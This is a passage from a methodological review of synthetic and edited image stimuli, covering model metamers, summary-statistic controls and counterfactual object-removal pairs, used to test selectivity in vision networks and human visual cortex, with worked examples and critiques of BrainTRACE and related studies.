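Photographs with the desired combination of similarities may be rare, so some researchers generate images instead. In *Increasing stimulus similarity drives nonmonotonic representational change in hippocampus*, Wammes, Norman and Turk-Browne (2022) used GoogLeNet to make eight pairs of abstract images. The intended correlation in the network's highest layers rose from 0 for the first pair to 1 for the last, while the correlations in lower and middle layers did not vary systematically. In the four highest layers, the actual correlations followed the intended ones closely (r = 0.97 to 0.99). When 30 people arranged the images on a screen by visual similarity, they put the pairs with higher intended correlations closer together.

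In *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to 12 layers of the same network. They generated 16 images and, for each layer, listed how similar every pair of images was. They then adjusted the pixels 1,800 times, which brought the correlations between the 12 lists close to zero. Two images could then be similar in one layer and dissimilar in the next, which seldom happens with photographs.

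Thirty people then viewed the images in a scanner. Nine of the 12 layers matched activity somewhere in the brain, and the regions for different layers overlapped less than they did with photographs. But the regions did not follow the expected order from early to late visual areas. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because the images contained no recognisable objects. For existing data on photographs, they propose a regression that tests each layer after removing what the other 11 can explain. The regression reduced the overlap about as much, although the regions it found varied from one set of photographs to another.

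### Model metamers

Model metamers, mentioned earlier as a check on scrambles, match activations themselves instead of similarities. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to minimise

$$\frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

where $A$ is the list of activations that a natural image produces at the chosen layer, $A'$ is the list for the synthetic image, and the double bars denote the length of a list treated as a vector. If $A$ is (3, 4) and $A'$ is (3, 3), the error is 1/5, or 0.2. The network's weights stayed fixed throughout.

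After 24,000 steps, Feather and colleagues kept an image only if it passed two tests. Its activations had to match the original's more closely than expected by chance, based on a million random pairs of training images. The network also had to assign it to the same one of 16 categories as the original.

People then sorted the metamers into the same categories, with a 6% chance of guessing correctly. For most networks, metamers from early layers were easy to recognise because they nearly matched the originals. In all ten standard networks, people recognised metamers from later layers less often, and their accuracy approached chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it fail, made late-layer metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than natural images.

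Image sets that match for one observer can therefore differ completely for another. A photograph of a dog and its late-layer metamer produce nearly the same activations in the network's late layers, but a person sees a dog in the photograph and noise in the metamer. If a researcher matched two image sets in a network's last layer and then showed them to people, a difference in brain activity between the sets could come from almost any visual property.

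### Why an exact early match cannot be a control

Early-layer metamers seem to be an ideal control when testing a later unit. The researcher would synthesise an image that produces the same early activations as a photograph, show both to the network, and attribute any difference in the later unit's response to something other than low-level properties.

In a purely feedforward network, there would be no difference to explain. If $g$ is the computation up to the early layer and $h$ is the rest of the computation up to the later unit, its response to image $x$ is

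$$r(x) = h(g(x))$$

If $g(x) = g(x')$, then $r(x) = r(x')$ for any $h$. The comparison would give zero for every later unit, whether it responds to faces, brightness or anything else. Broderick, Rufo and colleagues (2026), in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*, state the general principle that later stages cannot recover information an earlier stage has discarded, which is known as the data-processing inequality. Every metamer for an early stage is therefore also a metamer for the stages after it.

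Metamers match only approximately in practice, and later layers can amplify the remaining error. If an early activation is off by 0.01 and the later layers multiply the error by 50, the later unit's response will differ by 0.5. This difference would look like selectivity but would only reflect imperfect optimisation.

The images made by Wammes and colleagues avoid the problem. The two images in each pair were correlated in the early layers to roughly the same degree across pairs, but they were not identical there, so their differences could affect the late layers.

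The match must also cover every path to the later unit. Some networks have residual connections, which carry activations around one or more layers. Feather and colleagues matched such networks only at points where all the branches meet, because a match on a single branch does not guarantee a match in later layers.

### Matching a summary instead

A usable control matches a summary of the early activations but lets the activations themselves differ. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, did this with sound. They used 36 natural sounds, including speech and music, and a standard model of hearing whose filters respond to patterns of frequency over time. For each sound, they adjusted noise until every filter's outputs had the same histogram as for the original, but the order of the outputs in time could differ.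 Matching the full time courses would have been pointless, because they contain enough information to reconstruct the original sound accurately.

When people heard both versions in a scanner, their primary auditory cortex responded almost identically to them, but regions outside it responded differently, often less strongly to the synthetic sounds. On an error scale where 0 means identical responses and about 1 means no correspondence, one location in the primary area scored 0.10 and one outside it scored 0.73. Repeating the same sounds gave scores of 0.09 and 0.08, respectively. The usual approach of predicting responses to natural sounds from the filters had shown a much smaller difference between the areas, because the filters' outputs are correlated with other properties of natural sounds.

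For images, the equivalent is to match how strongly each early channel responds across the picture, without matching where it responds. The choice of summary for these responses determines what the control can show. Suppose an early channel has four positions and two later units use its output. Unit P subtracts 3 at each position, applies a ReLU and averages the results. Unit Q adds each pair of neighbouring positions, subtracts 6, applies a ReLU and averages over the three pairs.

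| Image | Early activations | Unit P | Unit Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Control with the same average | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Control with the same histogram | 4, 0, 4, 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Control with the same activations | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Only Q depends on which activations are next to each other. The histogram-matched control shows this because Q responds less to it than to the photograph, while P does not. Both units respond less to the average-matched control, so P also appears to depend on arrangement, although it only has a high threshold. If the control's activations are identical to the photograph's, neither unit's response differs between the two images.

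Matching the histogram of each channel's responses is a better control than matching their average when later units have thresholds, but it doesn't control how often two channels respond at the same place. Gram matrices, which *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) introduced as a summary of network layers, include these joint responses but not the full histogram.

Adding constraints brings the control closer to the photograph, and with enough of them the two cannot differ. The table shows how many numbers a control would have to match in Pool3 of VGG-16 for a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

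| Summary | Numbers to match |
|---|---|
| Average of each channel | 256 |
| Average of each channel in a 7 × 7 grid of windows | 12,544 |
| Gram matrix | 32,896 |
| Every activation | 200,704 |

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) compare complete texture models in *Image Quality Assessment*. The Gram-matrix model uses several layers and matches about 306,000 numbers, twice the number of values in the image. They infer that probably only the original image satisfies all of them, and that the synthetic images differ from it because the optimisation stops at an imperfect solution. If so, the difference between a photograph and such a control would depend on the optimiser. Ding and colleagues' own model uses only 1,475 averages, taken from the three colour channels and five convolutional layers, and still reproduces the appearance of many textures.

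Window size can be adjusted more gradually, as it can for feature-matched scrambles. Broderick and colleagues matched either average luminance alone or average luminance together with the average strength of different edge filters, in windows that grew larger away from the centre of gaze. The windows for luminance had to be about a quarter as wide as those for edge strength to make a synthetic image indistinguishable from the original, so the suitable window size depends on the statistic being matched.

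### Starting images

The optimisation's starting image can also make a control differ from a photograph. Broderick and colleagues' luminance-matched images kept the fine grain of the white noise they started from, because average luminance does not constrain fine detail. A unit in a later layer might respond to that grain.

People also found it much harder to tell two synthetic images apart than to tell a synthetic image from the original. One experienced observer could tell two synthetic images apart more easily when the synthesis started from different photographs instead of different noise. Controls that all start from noise may therefore resemble one another more than the matched statistics require, which can inflate d-prime.

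If the starting image is another photograph, traces of its contents can survive in the control. Phase noise with the original's amplitude spectrum is a reasonable compromise, because it has realistic amounts of fine detail but no objects. Making controls from several different starting images would show how much the unit's response depends on the starting image.

### Choosing the layer

The choice of which layer to match depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a unit responds to the arrangement of a face, the control should preserve eyes and mouths, so the matched layer must respond to features of that size. If the claim is that the unit responds to eyes, matching that same layer would put eyes in the control and remove the effect under study. Matching only the first layer avoids this, but any difference in the unit's response could then come from corners, textures, parts or whole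 objects.

Matching a summary at one layer does not match the layers before or after it. Ding and colleagues matched the averages of the first of their five convolutional layers, then the first two, and so on. When they matched all five, the synthetic texture looked similar to the original.

A researcher could make a series of controls that match photographs on the averages from the first layer, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. If the unit responded as strongly to the controls as to the photographs only once the third layer was matched, averages from the first three layers would be enough to explain its response to those images. This interpretation requires a good match at every step and similar leftover noise in all the controls.

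Matching images on a single early layer may not be enough when the observers are people. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) compared generated scenes with the originals using an AlexNet trained to tolerate blur. For scenes generated from the places where viewers had looked, greater similarity at each level of the network (early, middle and late layers) predicted more judgements that the two scenes were the same.

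### Whether a control works for another network

Using a different network to make the controls avoids the mathematical limit on exact matching, because the tested network can respond to differences that the other network does not. But the images may then not be matched in the tested network's early layers.

In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues measured how closely images matched for one network also match for another. They made images that one network represented almost identically to the originals, showed both sets to another network, and calculated how similar its representations of the two sets were on a scale from 0 to 1. The networks were 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

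| Networks compared | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity between originals and matched images, in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Two with standard training | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 |
| Two with adversarial training | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 |

The two networks in each row differed only in their random starting weights. With standard training, they represented ordinary images in nearly the same way, but images matched for one network were poorly matched for the other. Similar responses to photographs are therefore weak evidence that control images made for one network will work for another.

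These scores come from the layer just before the output. Nanda and colleagues found that networks generally shared less in later layers, which is encouraging for controls made from early layers. But good average results do not guarantee a match for every image. When they searched for images matched in one network and different in the other, the scores fell to 0.10 or less, even after adversarial training.

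Matching several networks at once may help. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) adjusted each image for ten steps with one network, then ten with the next, and so on in rotation. Other networks correctly classified late-layer metamers from a mixed group of convolutional networks 42% of the time on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments. Metamers from a group of standard transformers remained hard to recognise.

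Some of this improvement may come from the extra constraints, which leave less room for an image to differ from the original. The early-layer metamers also did worse than expected, with 48% correct, since an accurate early match should look almost like the original. Recognition is an indirect test of a control, because two images can receive the same label and still differ in brightness or texture. Lukas and colleagues matched whole activations, so their results do not show how well matching averages or histograms would transfer.

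As with scrambles, the direct test is to measure the chosen summary in the tested network's own layers. For a brain, the nearest equivalent is to record from early visual areas. Wammes and colleagues found that pairs of images with more similar late-layer activations also produced more similar activity in the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects. They had intended late-layer similarity to have no relationship with activity in V1, but pairs that were more similar in the late layers produced slightly less similar activity there (r = −0.11, p = 0.04). This could be chance, since several regions were tested, but it could also mean that the network's early layers did not capture a difference to which V1 responds.

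## Removing one object by image editing

Two sets of different photographs can never match in every statistic. Image editors built on generative models offer another approach. They can, for example, remove the cup from a photograph of a woman holding one and keep the rest of the image. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair, two images that should differ in only one thing. *From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman et al., 2026) used such pairs in BrainTRACE, an automated system that searches the human brain for regions that respond to a chosen concept, such as faces, handwriting or surfing.

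### Three kinds of image for each concept

BrainTRACE first uses a language model to describe varied images that contain the target concept. An image generator, FLUX.2, turns the descriptions into 300 positive images, 200 for choosing a brain region and 100 for testing it. The language model also names ten related concepts that may accompany the target but don't require it. For surfing, these might include a beach, a wave or a man fishing. FLUX.2 generates images of these too.

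FLUX.2 then edits 70 of the positive images, following up to ten instructions for each. Some edits remove the target and others replace it, for example swapping a human face for an animal's. Another model classifies each related or edited image as containing the target or not. This check can reject an edit that failed to remove a face, but it can't detect whether a successful removal also changed the lighting.

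A network predicted the fMRI responses to these images, which nobody viewed in a scanner. It was trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw about 10,000 photographs during fMRI. For any image, it estimates the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. Golbari and colleagues analysed the four people who completed every session and dropped voxels whose predicted and measured responses correlated below 0.2. A correlation of 0.2 means the prediction explains only 4% of the variation in a voxel's measured response, although some of the rest is noise.

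### The activation and specificity scores

Responses are in standard deviations from each voxel's average over the measured photographs. If $a(x)$ is a voxel's response to image $x$, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the positive images, the activation score is

$$S_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(x_i)$$

The first specificity score, $S_{\text{neg}}$, subtracts from this the average response to the ten related images that activate the voxel most. The second compares each positive image with its own edited versions $x_{i,k}$:

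$$S_{\text{edit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(a(x_i) - \max_k a(x_{i,k})\Big)$$

BrainTRACE compares each original image only with the edited version that produces the highest response. If a voxel responds with 1.6 to a portrait and with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to three edits of it, the portrait contributes 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7. The overall specificity score is the average of $S_{\text{neg}}$ and $S_{\text{edit}}$. BrainTRACE scores a region by averaging its voxels' responses and then applying the same formulas.

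### Results on predicted responses

Golbari and colleagues tested 260 concepts. They first used regions chosen by MindSimulator, an earlier method that selects for the highest predicted responses to photographs of a concept. In one person, 73.4% of these regions had negative specificity on new images. When BrainTRACE chose regions by specificity instead, 23% of the concepts had a region that failed and 38.7% had one that passed. These figures imply that BrainTRACE reported no region for the other 38% of concepts, and that about 37% of the regions it reported failed.

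Golbari and colleagues call regions that fail BrainTRACE's test false positives, but there is no independent record of which regions represent which concepts. Defining false positives this way gives an advantage to any method that selects regions by the same test.

The table below compares regions of 100 voxels, with results averaged over four people and each method's 50 best concepts. "Highest activation" selects voxels by their predicted responses to the generated positive images. "Filtered MindSimulator" discards photographs that don't clearly show the concept.

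| Method | Activation, predicted | Specificity against related images, predicted | Specificity against edits, predicted | Specificity against related images, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 2.76 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| MindSimulator | 1.89 | −0.44 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Filtered MindSimulator | 2.13 | −0.26 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| BrainTRACE | 2.05 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

Every method has a positive average score against edits. MindSimulator's overall specificity is negative (−0.11) only because it averages a score of 0.23 against edits with a score of −0.44 against related images. At least for these 50 concepts, removing the target usually lowered the predicted response. The high failure rate is therefore stronger evidence about responses to related images than about responses to edited pairs.

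### Results on measured responses

The checks on measured fMRI data use unedited photographs that people had already seen in the scanner, some showing the target and others showing a related concept without it. BrainTRACE has the highest measured specificity in the table, but it ranks voxels partly by measured specificity, calculated from other photographs. Without that criterion, its score falls from 0.71 to 0.45, close to the 0.41 of filtered MindSimulator. Ranking voxels by the edit score alone raises specificity against edits to 1.42 but gives a measured specificity of only 0.21, hardly better than choosing voxels by activation.

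A significance test gives similar results. For each of 260 concept-person pairs, Golbari and colleagues tested whether the region's score was higher for its target than for other concepts. At the 5% level, 173 regions passed for predicted specificity against related images and 101 for predicted specificity against edits, but only 47 passed for measured specificity. About 13 would pass by chance. Golbari and colleagues note that the dataset has few suitable photographs for many concepts, which would make real effects hard to detect. Wrong predictions would also reduce the number of regions that pass for measured specificity, and the existing data can't separate the two explanations.

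The predictions put broad categories in the right places. Of the 100 voxels with the highest specificity for each category, 99% for bodies, 99% for words, 90% for faces and 74% for places lay inside regions that ordinary localisers had identified. This is reassuring about the predicting network, but it doesn't test how the network responds to edited pictures.

The edit scores describe the outputs of an artificial network trained to imitate a brain. If the network learned to predict a face region's response partly from necks and shoulders, which usually accompany faces in photographs, its prediction could stay high after an edit removed the face, even if the real region's response would fall. The project page's title, *From Activation to Causality*, suggests more than these data can support, because a causal claim about the brain would require scanning people while they look at the edited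 images.

### What else changes when an object disappears

Even a perfect edit changes low-level statistics, because the removed object had edges, colours and fine detail. Suppose a face covers 10% of a photograph and has an image contrast of 0.30, while the rest has a contrast of 0.20 and the same mean intensity. If the editor fills the gap with a smooth wall whose contrast is 0.05, the contrast of the whole picture falls from 0.21 to 0.19, but the contrast inside the gap falls to a sixth of its original value. A unit whose receptive field lies there could respond much less because of the lower contrast alone.

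Blur can change in the same way. If the background is out of focus, extending it into the gap also removes a sharp area. Replacing the object avoids some of these problems. For example, one of BrainTRACE's edits for the concept of text keeps a sign's shape and surroundings but replaces its words with abstract shapes.

According to *CrimEdit* (2025), ordinary inpainting models, which fill a marked area of a picture, often add unwanted random objects to it. Tools trained on pairs of images with and without an object can remove both the object and its visual effects, such as a shadow.

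Removing an object can change the image well beyond the gap it leaves. Many editors compress the whole picture into a smaller internal code, alter the code and decode the result. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found that this changes fine detail even in areas meant to stay unchanged. Encoding and decoding alone accounted for 97% of the change in the background's spectrum. BrainTRACE reduces the mismatch by using generated images as its originals, so both images in a pair carry traces of the generator. But the edited images went through the process again, with 15 generation steps instead of the 35 used for the originals.

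Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original pixels outside the edited area. This makes the background identical in both images, but it can leave a seam around that area and bring back the removed object's shadow.

### A control edit that leaves the concept in place

BrainTRACE has no control for the effects of editing itself. The closest existing control is in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which removes objects from photographs and measures how far a model's answer probabilities shift, on a scale from 0 to 1. For this control, the same editor processed the same 500 photographs with instructions to preserve their content.

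| When the model answers | Shift after editing with no removal | Shift after removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 0.035 | 0.096 |
| After reasoning step by step | 0.079 | 0.138 |

Removing an object had a larger effect in both cases, but editing without removal produced 36% of that shift in the first case and 57% in the second. These shifts are in answer probabilities, and a single unit could be more or less sensitive. The study also rejected edits that changed more than 20% of the pixels, or in which less than half of the changed area overlapped the intended object. Only 36% of the candidates from one dataset and 41% from the other passed its filters, which suggests that an unfiltered set might contain many flawed pairs.

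An instruction to change nothing controls for encoding and decoding, but not for losing an object and gaining a patch of fill. A better control would remove something else of the same size and leave the concept in place. For a portrait in a living room, the editor could remove the face from one copy and a lamp from another. The lamp should resemble the face in area, image contrast, sharpness and distance from the centre. If $r_0$ is a unit's response to the original, $r_{\text{face}}$ its response with the face removed and $r_{\text{lamp}}$ its response with the lamp removed, the corrected effect is

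$$(r_0 - r_{\text{face}}) - (r_0 - r_{\text{lamp}}) = r_{\text{lamp}} - r_{\text{face}}$$

Suppose the response is 10 to the original image, 4 with the face removed and 8 with the lamp removed. Removing the face lowers the response by 6, but removing the lamp also lowers it by 2, so the corrected effect of the face is 4. The response to the original cancels out of this calculation, which leaves a comparison between two images that have each been edited once. A fourth image with neither face nor lamp would complete a factorial design and allow a test of pure insertion, the assumption that the face has the same effect with or without the lamp.

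Unedited image pairs, with and without an object, would provide another check. *ControlFill* (2025) evaluates its removals against RORD, a collection of such pairs. Any difference between a unit's responses to the real empty scene and the edited one would measure the editor's contribution, along with the effect of any mistakes in reconstructing the scene.

### How the hardest edit lowers the score

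Taking the highest response among several edits prevents weak responses from hiding a strong one. For example, a region that responds as strongly to animal faces as to human ones isn't specific to human faces, but averaging its response to an animal face with its responses to nine blank walls would hide this. However, the highest of several varying responses tends to lie above their average, and the gap grows with the number of edits.

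Suppose responses to different edits of an image are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7. The table gives the expected edit score when removing the concept lowers the average response by 1 and when it has no effect.

| Number of edits | Average response falls by 1 | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.81 |
| 10 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

With ten edits, a region can fail even though removing the concept clearly lowers its average response. A score of zero is therefore a strict threshold, and a negative score doesn't show that the concept has no effect. The test is also stricter for concepts with more edits that pass the automatic check.

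One bad edit can decide the result, because an edit that leaves the concept visible is likely to produce the highest response. If 5% of edits do this and the check misses them, a set of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one. The same problem affects the related images. The ten highest of about 90 normally distributed responses average about 1.7 standard deviations above the overall mean. Golbari and colleagues found that pictures meant to exclude sky, reflections or lighting contrast often still contained them, and selecting the highest responses tends to pick these pictures.

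A researcher could make ten edits that remove the face and ten control edits that remove other objects, then subtract the highest response to the face-removal edits from the highest response to the control edits. If neither kind of removal affected the unit, and responses varied equally within both sets, the expected difference would be zero. Also reporting the average response to each set would show whether a negative score came from most of the edits or from a single unusual one.

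### Well-matched pairs from a narrow range

Better pairs don't solve every problem. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, argue that "one cannot infer selectivity from selective sampling". They examined a face-selective region of the fusiform gyrus using fMRI responses to pictures from the Things collection. When they compared nine face concepts with nine object concepts, the region responded much more to faces, as localisers have shown many times. When they ranked all 720 concepts by response, the values declined gradually, with no boundary between faces and everything else. The top ten included animals and body parts as well as faces.

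Even perfect counterfactual pairs could lead to a wrong conclusion about what a unit is selective for. Suppose that removing a human face lowers a unit's activation from 10 to 4, while removing a hand or a cat lowers it from 9 to 4. An experimenter who edited only faces would correctly conclude that faces affect the unit, but would be wrong to call it a face unit.

BrainTRACE partly meets this objection, because it includes related concepts and its significance test compares a region's score for the target with its scores for others. But a language model chooses the alternatives, and Golbari and colleagues accept that a region may be specific only relative to those tested. Sampling many kinds of object covers more alternatives but doesn't separate the properties they share. Among 720 kinds of object, those with faces also share colours, outlines and textures, so a smooth ranking can't show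 which property produces it. Testing many concepts with edited pairs and control edits would address both problems.

Ritchie and colleagues also apply their criticism to research on deep networks, which often tests for selectivity with the same few categories. They also object that large brain datasets usually involve a single task. This matters less for an image classifier because it processes every picture in the same way.

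### Edited pairs shown to network units

Researchers have begun to use edited images to test units in vision networks directly, without having to predict a brain's response. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) first used a language model and an image generator to find a label for each unit, here a whole channel. They then removed the labelled object from photographs and measured the units again. In a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places, removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding unit almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer had a smaller effect.

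These examples are striking, but removing a volcano can change much of a photograph, and there was no control edit of similar size. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the editor sometimes failed to remove the object or added artefacts, so when activation stayed high, they couldn't always tell whether the label or the edit was wrong.

Automated agents can also run such experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives a language model tools for generating and editing images and for finding the pictures that most activate a unit. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a similar agent reads the unit's activation after each small experiment, revises its hypothesis and gives the unit a label after at most 25 rounds. Control edits would be easy to add to its instructions.

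*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes the network's activity instead of editing the image directly. It alters a sparse feature, a pattern of activity across units that appears for few images, then reconstructs the image to see what changed. This could reveal properties that an experimenter wouldn't have thought to edit, but the reconstruction may add details that usually accompany the feature.

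When an edit replaces one object with another, a fall in a unit's activation could come from removing the first object or from adding the second. Adding an object can lower activation because a unit can respond to the absence of something, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show in *What is Missing?*. For example, a network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed.

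Suppose a person's body produces a response of 5 in a unit, a human face has no effect, and a dog's snout lowers the response by 3.

| Image | Response |
|---|---|
| Person with a human face | 5 |
| Face replaced with a dog's | 2 |
| Face hidden behind a plain board | 5 |

The replacement alone would make the unit look selective for human faces. BrainTRACE's rule would use the board, which produces the higher response, and give a score of zero. The rule protects against this error only if at least one edit removes the face without adding anything that suppresses the unit. Hesse and colleagues also recommend looking for suppression before the ReLU, because after it a suppressed unit looks the same as an unaffected one that was already silent.
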